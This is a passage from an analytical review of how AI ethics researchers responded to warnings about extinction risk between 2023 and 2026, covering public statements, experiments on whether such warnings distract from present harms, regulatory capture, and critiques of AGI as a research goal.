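3. If the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. If they thought the danger was further off, then more urgent harms should come first.

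The third reason leaves out the most likely case, in which a danger is too distant to justify shutting everything down today but takes so long to prepare for that the work has to start now. Towns, for example, build flood defences without evacuating in the meantime. Lazar and his co-authors partly accepted this, since they wanted precautions against risks that had not yet appeared and thought extreme risks should be part of the conversation but not dominate it.

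Their best argument was that there was little reason to expect governments to handle a future AI that nobody understands if those governments would not do the hard work of regulating the systems already in use. A regulator that has learned to inspect welfare algorithms and chatbots will at least have inspectors, legal powers and some experience when something more dangerous comes along.

### The FAccT statement

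The FAccT conference met in Chicago in June, and its executive committee issued a *Statement on AI Harms and Policy*. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* contrasted it with the two earlier petitions and described it as focused on harm that AI was already doing. The statement's five sentences are worded more openly than the article suggests, although that reading is natural given the examples, which are algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation.

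The signatories begin by welcoming "the growing calls" to develop AI in ways that protect public interests and fundamental rights. By June 2023, the most prominent calls had come from the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. The signatories may be politely acknowledging both organizations, or reminding readers that the calls worth welcoming are the ones about rights.

Next they write that their research "has long anticipated" the harmful impacts of AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability". With the first phrase they claim to have seen these harms before others did, which probably reflects some annoyance that newcomers were getting the attention. The second phrase can be read in two ways. Someone who studies welfare offices may take it to mean that a crude formula can ruin a life as surely as GPT-4 can, while a safety researcher may take it to cover systems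 far more capable than GPT-4, including ones that don't exist yet.

The signatories then praise research on how to "design, audit, or resist" AI systems, a phrase that covers both people who want to improve a product and people who want to get rid of it. The conference was divided on this. In FAccT's programme, the organisers of a session on "theories of change" that month wrote that some members wanted to dismantle many technologies, while others hoped to make them fairer from inside the industry. Finally, the signatories tell policymakers that "we already have tools to help build a safer technological future". Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control a superhuman machine could still sign this, because the tools could help without being enough.

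The words "general intelligence", "extinction", "hype" and "distraction" do not appear anywhere in the text. Nor does it rank present harms above future ones.

More than 250 people signed, including Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Raji and Narayanan. Several researchers who worried about extinction also signed, including Andrew Critch, David Krueger, Roman Yampolskiy and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. These four also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, as did Vincent Conitzer, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Zachary Kenton. At least eight people therefore signed both texts, a small share of the 250 but enough to show that researchers could support both causes.

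The list shows less about what the signatories had in common. Yampolskiy has long argued that people may be unable to control advanced AI. Nuria Oliver, who also signed, co-wrote an article in The Conversation that month, *Let’s focus on AI’s tangible risks*, which called superhuman AI "an even more speculative concept" than general AI. Both could accept the statement because it left out what they disagreed about. Signing it therefore does not show that Gebru had come to fear extinction or that Critch had stopped fearing it.

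The list is also a poor sample of the conference. The site invited visitors to sign, and the names include artists, a few people with no affiliation, and at least one person who appears twice. Bender, Mitchell, McMillan-Major and Whittaker are not on it. They may have found the text too mild or been too busy to sign.

One signatory, Alondra Nelson, did give her view of future risks. Nelson, a former acting director of the White House office that published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, shared the FAccT statement on Twitter together with the view of a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study. The group thought that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" needed urgent attention. That view goes beyond anything in the FAccT statement, and her post is better evidence of her position than her signature.

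None of the descriptions of panels and workshops at FAccT in 2023 mentions AGI or extinction. Like the conference's papers, these sessions were mostly about other things, including electronic monitoring of prisoners, welfare systems, face recognition and the automation of care for the elderly. Gebru took part in sessions on image generators that copy artists' work and on hate speech in the Horn of Africa. Researchers could still take broad and powerful models seriously without discussing AGI. One workshop dealt with policy for language models, and its organisers thought these might change society as much as the internet had.

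### From *Nature* to Bletchley Park

Later in the same month as the FAccT statement, Nature published an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, that gave two reasons why doomsday talk was harmful. First, stories about an all-powerful machine encourage countries to race to build it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, the stories let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

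The first reason would apply even if the danger were real. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and his warning helped to start the American programme that built one. That is a reason to choose warnings carefully, but *Nature* went further and told people to stop giving them. In July, Price and Connelly (2023) objected in *Nature and the Machines* to critics who wanted to push the question aside or "into the distant future". Huw Price, a philosopher, had signed the extinction statement.

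In August, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Bender made much the same argument as the editorial. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they wrote that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". That month Alan Chan, who had signed the FAccT statement, took a different view in TIME. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, he and Brauner argued that people should talk about both kinds of harm, and that work on current problems could help prevent extinction.

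Buolamwini argued in the autumn for focusing on present harms. In a passage quoted in the blog post *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she pointed out that police robots and self-driving cars with faulty pedestrian tracking could already kill someone without being superintelligent. That is true, and people who talk only about superintelligence tend to forget it. She then wrote that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real". This does not follow, because a flood that has not happened yet can be more dangerous than a pipe that is leaking today. Her own examples also show that a machine can be dangerous without being sentient.

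The year's last big dispute was over the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two days before it opened, more than 100 civil society organisations wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. In the part that UNI Global Union quotes, the signatories called the summit a closed-door event, "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems built by the invited companies.

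The letter contains two complaints, one about the agenda and one about the guest list. The second is stronger, because ordinary people have at least as much reason to want a say if AI might kill everyone as they do if it might only put them out of work. The letter is weaker evidence of what ethics researchers thought, because unions and rights groups organised it, although some academics signed.

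### How the statements compare

The table sets six of the statements against the four questions about general AI.

| Statement | Is human-level AI near? | Do current models have broad abilities? | Should people attend to them now? | Does talk of general AI do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | No date | Yes, nearly competitive with people | Yes, and pause training | No answer |
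| "Stochastic Parrots" authors, March | No date; "digital minds" are imaginary | No; such claims inflate what models can do | Yes, by regulating the companies | Yes |
| Data & Society, April | No answer | No direct answer, but AI could upend society | Yes, through laws based on rights | Yes, it hides the power of a few firms |
| Extinction statement, May | No date | No answer | Yes, to prevent extinction | No answer |
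| Lazar and colleagues, May | No date; probably needs a major advance | Capabilities have leapt forward | Yes, with urgent harms first | Yes, if it dominates |
| FAccT statement, June | No answer | No answer | Yes, at all levels of capability | No answer |

None of the six texts gives a date for human-level AI. Lazar and colleagues came closest, but they mostly described what they thought the signatories of the extinction statement believed. These texts therefore can't show whether ethics researchers expected general AI sooner than they had in 2016.

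The critics disagreed about current AI abilities. Gebru and her co-authors thought that talk of human-competitive systems exaggerated what the models could do. Lazar and colleagues accepted that capabilities had leapt forward and argued about priorities. The AI Now Institute's *Large-Scale AI Models*, also from 2023, objected that the name "foundation model" made these systems look like a step towards AGI, which it called a fuzzy term.

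Researchers agreed much more on the third question. Every ethics text in the table calls for action on AI now, and for most of them that clearly includes large language models. In 2016 someone who dismissed general AI could also ignore general-purpose systems, because there were hardly any. By 2023 the harshest critics of the idea of "digital minds" were also demanding to see the training data.

The best-known researchers and the FAccT conference differed most on whether talk of general AI does harm. Bender, Whittaker, Raji and Gebru all said it did. The FAccT statement took no position, although Gebru and Raji signed it. Gebru put her name to three texts in under three months: the reply to the pause letter, the brief on the AI Act and the FAccT statement. Only the first attacks longtermism. Her views presumably had not changed, but she was writing for a different audience and with different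 co-signatories each time.

Ordinary members of FAccT may have been more relaxed about AGI talk than their famous colleagues, but the FAccT statement can't establish this, because the committee had to find words that hundreds of people would sign. Lazar signed it as a committee member only weeks after he had publicly argued that extinction from AI was not a global priority.

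## Does talk of future AI take attention from present harms?

Crawford and Calo called fears about future AI a distraction in 2016, and critics of the 2023 letters said the same. They rarely offered evidence that work on present harms had suffered. A few researchers began looking for such evidence in late 2023.

### Fixed pools and spillovers

The distraction argument has three premises:

1. Attention, money and legislators' time are limited.
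2. Future AI and present harms draw on the same pool of them.
3. When the two compete, future AI wins.

If all three premises are true, talk of future AI leaves less attention for present harms. Nobody disputes the first premise, but it doesn't imply the second, because a newspaper that prints more about extinction can make room by printing less about house prices.

Olle Häggström is a mathematician who sympathizes mostly with AI safety. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he suggested that attention to future AI may instead make people more interested in AI's effects on society generally, and that some of this interest may extend to present harms.

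Suppose that newspapers print 100 articles a month about the risks of AI, 80 on present harms and 20 on future AI. A famous scientist then warns of extinction, and future AI's share of the coverage rises to half.

| | Future AI | Present harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| After, if the pool is fixed | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| After, if the pool grows by 40% | 70 | 70 | 140 |
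| After, if the pool doubles | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Suppose 80 of 100 newspaper articles about AI cover present harms, and that share then falls to 50%. If the total stays at 100, present harms get 30 fewer articles. If it grows to 140, they get 10 fewer; at 160, they get the same number as before; and at 200, they get 20 more. An ethics researcher may therefore sincerely feel crowded out even in a month when newspapers print more about bias than ever before.

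The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025) says that hostility to AI ethics has turned the American administration against even the word "safety", so it won't listen to warnings about extinction. If that is right, spillover can reduce attention to both topics as well as increase it. Häggström thought the effect could go either way and that only evidence could settle it.

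### Experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the argument on 10,800 people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

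Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

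The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising the capability rating for such risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings for those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
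|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested many hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some results will look significant by chance.

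Six of the seven changes are rises, but only the one in Study 1 passes the threshold. The blog post about complements overstates this result when it claims that the headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms. The fall in perceived impact in Study 2 narrowly misses the threshold, and a defender of the distraction argument could fairly cite it. The fall did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one for each kind of risk. Study 3's figures are consistent with a drop of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not with one of 0.42.

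Participants also thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and much more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had seen. This counts against the third premise, at least for the public.

This kind of experiment shows how a few headlines affect a person in one sitting, but not how years of coverage do. It is also a poor guide to the behavior of funders, legislators and editors, because a participant can give both risks a 9, but a foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to work on bias and all of it to work on extinction. Editors have limited front-page space, and parliamentary committees have limited sitting days. Legislators may also be influenced more by the people who meet with them than by how voters feel. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against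 distraction in individuals, but leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

An earlier, much smaller experiment had a similar result. Friedrich surveyed students in 2023 for a four-week course project, reported in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*. The survey had 82 respondents, according to Friedrich's summary, *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI*. People who answered questions about AI safety first were no less concerned about AI bias afterwards, and they supported policies against it somewhat more (a standardised effect of 0.23). Concern about the two subjects was also correlated (0.28), but this may only mean that some people worry more than others.

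The increase in policy support is weak evidence of spillover. Friedrich measured perceived significance, support for policy and support for research funding, and tested the effect in both directions, which makes at least six comparisons. Even if the order of the questions made no difference, at least one of six independent comparisons would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level about 26% of the time.

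### Money, laws and searches after the warnings

In December 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side, published a review that covered institutions as well as the public. Grunewald looked at what had happened since the warnings that spring:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights.
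- **Searches.** People searched Google for Bender, Buolamwini, Gebru, Raji and Whittaker about as often as before the warnings, or more often.
- **Followers.** Prominent critics of present harms seemed to gain Twitter followers faster than before.
- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation had given DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021, and gave it $1.1 million for two years in August 2023. That raised its yearly support from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on present harms.

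At the Bletchley Park summit, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that existential risk takes attention from present harms, but gave it little weight because international meetings naturally take up global dangers. This discounts the evidence a little too much, because a biased model that a company sells in fifty countries is also a global problem.

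The main confounder is ChatGPT, which raised interest in almost everything about AI at about the same time. Work on present harms might have gained even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grunewald tried to account for general interest in AI with a statistical model of the search data, and most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, rose by 0.3. The model assumes that no other influence affects both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted was probably false. The grants are also ambiguous evidence, because foundations can take months to decide and may have settled some of them before the warnings.

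Häggström mentioned the confounders but thought the review pointed "quite clearly" to a substantial gain for AI ethics that year. This is a fair description of 2023, and it rules out the idea that talk of extinction made work on present harms shrink. That work might still have grown faster without such talk.

Later events also cast doubt on the premise that future risk wins more attention than present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because, he said, it overlooked smaller, specialised models. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but Newsom's decisions are a matter of public record.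 *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to act on AI risk, conclude in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation.

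Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing prejudice from training data may reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a regulator with a small staff might have to choose which to work on.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics of the 2023 extinction statement, later wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind over a year earlier. In the same post, which *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes, he welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's paper. He treated distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy as a separate worry from distraction in individual opinion, but thought that events had not supported it either. He wrote that the ethics and safety coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

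### Regulatory capture

The strongest remaining version of the argument is that companies may talk about distant dangers to get rules that suit them. For instance, a company might publicly ask for licences for superhuman systems that nobody has built, while its lobbyists quietly persuade lawmakers to drop a duty to test today's hiring software for bias. This could happen even if voters were as worried about bias as ever and foundations were as generous. Deepak P (2024) argues similarly in *AI Safety* that governments and corporations dominate talk of safety, and that this talk has already influenced some regulation, perhaps for the worse.

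Economists and political scientists call the general problem regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define it as industry influence causing a policy that harms the public interest. They interviewed experts in early 2024, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss) as a channel of industry influence. One AI ethics researcher said that the focus on text and image generators meant policing, surveillance and military uses were ignored. Others worried that companies' voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's rules for scaling up its models, were setting the agenda for regulation.

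This supports the claim that companies influence which risks get attention, but gives less support to the claim that they do so by talking about distant dangers. The arguments the experts heard from companies were mostly about an arms race with China, economic growth and the need to choose between safety and innovation. Most experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors.

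Newer evidence is similar. Birhane, Angius and colleagues analysed 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (FAccT, June 2026) and found 249 instances of tactics such as lobbying, private meetings and disregard for existing laws. In 49 of the articles they also found narratives that justified the tactics, and they sorted these narratives into 11 kinds. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of all articles) and that it is red tape (15%), followed by appeals to the national interest. None of the 11 was about extinction or superhuman AI.

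This is good evidence against the lobbying version, because Birhane and colleagues are severe critics of the industry and their sample covered the period of the Bletchley summit. But they were looking for narratives that excuse companies from regulation, so they may have missed executives who ask to be regulated. Reporters also see little of what happens in private meetings. Birhane and colleagues make no claim about what caused any particular rule.

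They mention one case that fits the distraction argument rather well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI became weaker with each draft, until protections for human rights were optional. The code still called for makers of the most capable models to assess more distant dangers, such as loss of control. This doesn't show that attention to distant risks weakened the protections against present ones, since companies had commercial reasons to resist both kinds of duty. Without the talk of losing control, they might have obtained a code with neither.

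Executives who warn of danger are still asking for regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head wants the federal government to impose his proposed rules on all frontier companies, and that the idea has met with little enthusiasm elsewhere. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, told the two companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Sacks preferred product liability to a system of official approval.

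The lobbying version predicts a request like Amodei's, but an executive who sincerely feared AI would also want the rules to bind competitors, whose models could be just as dangerous. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a proposal that Congress has not adopted does not count as capture. Even if it became law and favoured Anthropic, someone would still have to show that it had displaced protection against present harms.

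Anxiety about privacy or biased algorithms can lead to regulatory capture as easily as anxiety about extinction. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how public anxiety can push lawmakers to act quickly on a technology they don't understand, so they turn to the dominant companies for expertise, and those companies have their own interests. Companies can also use the distraction argument themselves. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

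There is strong evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harms. The evidence is weaker against the claim that these warnings reduce funding or legislation to address those harms. Companies may also have used talk of distant risks to lobby against protections from present harms, but this is mostly untested. Researchers would need to know what companies privately told legislators about distant risks and which protections then disappeared from draft laws.

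## What positions on general AI did ethics researchers hold by 2025?

Few signers of the short public statements of 2023 explained in full what they thought about general AI. Over the next two years, several ethics researchers did so in long papers, essays and books. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others argued that AGI is a bad goal whether or not anyone can reach it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to transform society, but only over decades. Seth Lazar, Iason Gabriel and Margaret Mitchell wanted ethics researchers to prepare for systems more capable than those already in use. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that familiar harms could add up to an existential catastrophe.

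A researcher can hold more than one of these views. In February 2025, for example, Mitchell co-authored a paper against AGI as a goal and another about the dangers of highly capable agents.

### AGI as a harmful or empty goal

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that AGI had become a dominant goal in AI because of a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. The beliefs' initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of them involve enhancing humans, settling space or creating minds greater than our own. Gebru and Torres traced the values behind these beliefs to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argued that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread in the movement to build AGI. As a result,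 they wrote, the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while its members talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

The main objection to the label "TESCREAL" is that it groups together people who disagree. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan contrasted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Brennan granted that the two men share some unusual assumptions, such as that minds descended from humanity should spread through space, and that an outsider needs to know this to follow their argument. But many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thought the real disagreement was about facts, such as whether AI might drive humanity extinct in 30 years. People who don't believe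 it might will worry more about climate change.

Brennan is right about this, and an idea's origins are poor evidence of whether it is true. Gebru and Torres also claim that the prejudices persist and shape the systems. But *Gender Shades* had found serious bias in narrow programs that only guessed a person's sex from a photograph, so an AGI movement isn't needed to explain such harm.

Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is better. They urged researchers to work on defined tasks for which safety protocols can be developed. An engineer who certifies a lift knows how much it will carry and can test it with a heavier load. Nobody can test a system this way if its makers advertise it as able to learn and act in any environment, because it has no standard operating conditions.

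A critic can point out that engineers test ordinary computers, which are also general-purpose machines, without listing every program people might run. Engineers can do this because a computer's makers can specify what each instruction does. A chatbot's makers can't specify what it will do with each request, so they have to either limit it to uses that someone has tested or accept that people will use it in untested ways. Gebru and Torres would choose the limit, which makes testing possible but gives up useful applications that no one thought of in advance.

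In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic case against AGI as a goal, without mentioning eugenics. They described six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They thought all six already existed and that talk of AGI made them worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
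| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals and think they agree | Companies, reporters and researchers all say "AGI" without a shared definition |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague terms lead to claims that nobody can refute | Researchers credit a model with "imagination" because it links objects to a wider scene |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice about values as a technical matter | They define "universal intelligence" without asking which abilities are worth having |
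| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck decide which goals win | Researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and reputation |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | They promise a general system without saying what kind of generality people need |
| Normalized exclusion | The people affected, and experts in other fields, have no say in the goals | AI researchers claim to match human intelligence but ignore psychologists' debates about it |

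Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found at least eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, such as doing many tasks, handling data unlike the training data, and accepting many kinds of input. A program could be general in one sense but not in another, so a promise to make AI "more general" is too vague to show what to build or how to check it. They recommended that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals instead of one, and include more communities and disciplines when choosing them.

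Blili-Hamelin and colleagues considered the main objection to their view, which was that the field could keep AGI as a goal but define it better. Some researchers had already proposed levels of AGI, similar to the standard levels of automation for cars, which would at least make disagreements explicit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conceded that such efforts might avoid the problems they saw in pursuing AGI. But they argued that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unites the field around one vision, which conflicts with having many specific ones. They also argued that the term has such strong cultural associations that careful definitions won't stop people from projecting utopias and disasters onto it. If the field must have an overarching goal, they suggested "the support and benefit of human beings".

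This last suggestion is at least as vague as AGI, and a company can claim to be pursuing it just as easily. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that there are established ways to check whether a product helps its users. That is true of a product like a hearing aid, but less true of a whole field of research. They also gave plausible reasons why talk of AGI would worsen the traps, but they didn't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't.

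The paper's argument doesn't depend on AGI being impossible or remote, so progress in AI can't refute it. People who fear that AGI might cause human extinction can also accept the argument, since they have an obvious reason to want researchers to pursue a different goal. One of the paper's 16 authors, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk.

The AI Now Institute focused on how companies benefit from the idea of AGI. In *The AGI Mythology*, part of its 2025 report, it called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed concern about data centres' emissions. He said that people aren't organised to solve climate change, implying that society should build more data centres and let AGI solve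 it. Unlike earlier technical fixes, AGI could be promoted without an explanation of how it would work. The institute argued that promises of AGI also keep investment flowing to the few companies that already control the data and computing power, and give governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI people already use.

The AI Now Institute supported its scepticism with a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is a fair reason to doubt a company that says AGI is two years away. It is weaker evidence that AGI is remote, because companies don't have to rely on scaling alone, and by 2025 they were also training models to reason through problems step by step. The institute also cited the Strategic Computing Initiative, a failed programme on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in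 the 1980s, and which the institute said had also depended on more computing power and data. But scaling has since worked very well for language models, so the programme's failure doesn't show whether further scaling will work.

The argument about power would be stronger without the claim that AI is weak. If AGI did everything its promoters say, the companies that owned it would be far more powerful than they are now. The institute notes this in passing but writes much more about how shallow current models are.

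Bender criticized the wider term "artificial intelligence". In 2025, she and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book for general readers about the industry's hype. The following January, Bender (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that the phrase "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and it never has". The computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. She thinks it was a marketing term even then, because they needed a label for very different research problems. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, recommend films, match photographs of faces and produce text. She argued that using one name for all of these creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, when they are separate systems and "all purpose-built".

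This advice is useful to anyone who reads that "AI" has made a discovery or cut off someone's benefits, since the systems involved may have almost nothing in common. It doesn't fit large language models very well, because a chatbot, unlike a program that predicts protein shapes, has no single purpose. Bender distinguished three meanings of generalisation: a system works on data it hasn't seen, a type of algorithm can be trained for different tasks, or researchers seek an algorithm that learns as flexibly as a person. She objected mainly to the third. None of the three quite covers a single trained model that already does many tasks, though such models are why many ethics researchers took up the subject.

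Bender's position had not softened by August 2026, when she announced a newsletter article on how to leave the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" and move towards "firm 'AI' resistance".

Gebru also held much the same position in autumn 2026, when she won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms and hype. In an October interview with Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei marketed "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbied to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. The self-regulation charge fits Amodei poorly, since he had publicly asked Congress to impose rules on every frontier company, though Gebru might answer that he wants to design those rules himself.

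Gebru was blunter in November. In the podcast episode *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said she kept having to explain to reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". She recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She said the current warnings were "the same old, same old, basically, with more money".

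She may well be right about the executives' motives. But a machine can be dangerous without being godlike, and an unreliable system can do more damage than a reliable one if people give it enough control. Her exchange with Musk supports Brennan's view of the dispute, because she and Musk disagreed about what AI could do, and neither needed a theory of the far future to make their case.

### Powerful technology, slow change

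Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor accepted far more of what the companies say about AI's importance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they used "normal" to describe even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They meant the phrase "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice to treat AI as a tool that people can and should control. They contrasted this view with one of AI as something like a separate species, and called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

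Their prediction of slow change depends on separating three things that happen at different speeds:

- **Methods** are the technical advances, such as a better language model.
- **Applications** are the products that developers build with them, such as a code editor that uses the model.
- **Adoption** is what happens when people and organisations start using the products and change how they work.

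A hospital or a court may need decades to reorganise around a method that a laboratory can improve in months. Narayanan often compares this with the electrification of factories. A steam engine used to drive a whole factory through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power, and it didn't work. They took about 40 years to discover that electricity could carry power to wherever workers needed it, and that they could therefore arrange the factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired people, and legislators had to write new labour laws.

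The most detailed objection came from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence before disputing it. The two researchers had found about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly for safety reasons. For example, a program for detecting sepsis in hospital patients had looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

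The AI Futures Project argued that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that institutions such as hospitals are among the most cautious. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis program, but its doctors can start using ChatGPT immediately. In one study, 76% of doctors said they had used it for clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Most of this adoption happened without any institution deciding on it. The forecasters also thought AI companies mattered most, since they face little regulation, know how to use their own models, and can use each new model to help build the next.

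Narayanan and Kapoor noted that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, a faster adoption than the personal computer's, but that they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, giving the example of Amazon, where the average person spends only a few minutes a week.

Both sides are probably right about what they measured. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot has adopted AI without reorganising the hospital. Economic growth may depend on that reorganisation, but harm often doesn't, because a single doctor can give a patient the wrong dose. The slow adaptation of institutions is therefore better evidence about AI's effect on the economy than about its risks.

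The biggest disagreement was about where the risks come from. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's benefits and risks arose mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of laboratory progress mattered less. But slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection if a company's own use of AI can produce a dangerously capable system before anyone sells it.

Narayanan returned to the argument in a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said AI was as transformative as the Industrial Revolution and added, "We're not AI skeptics." He now split adoption into two stages, early use and the much slower adaptation of organisations, and said the second had not really begun even in software engineering.

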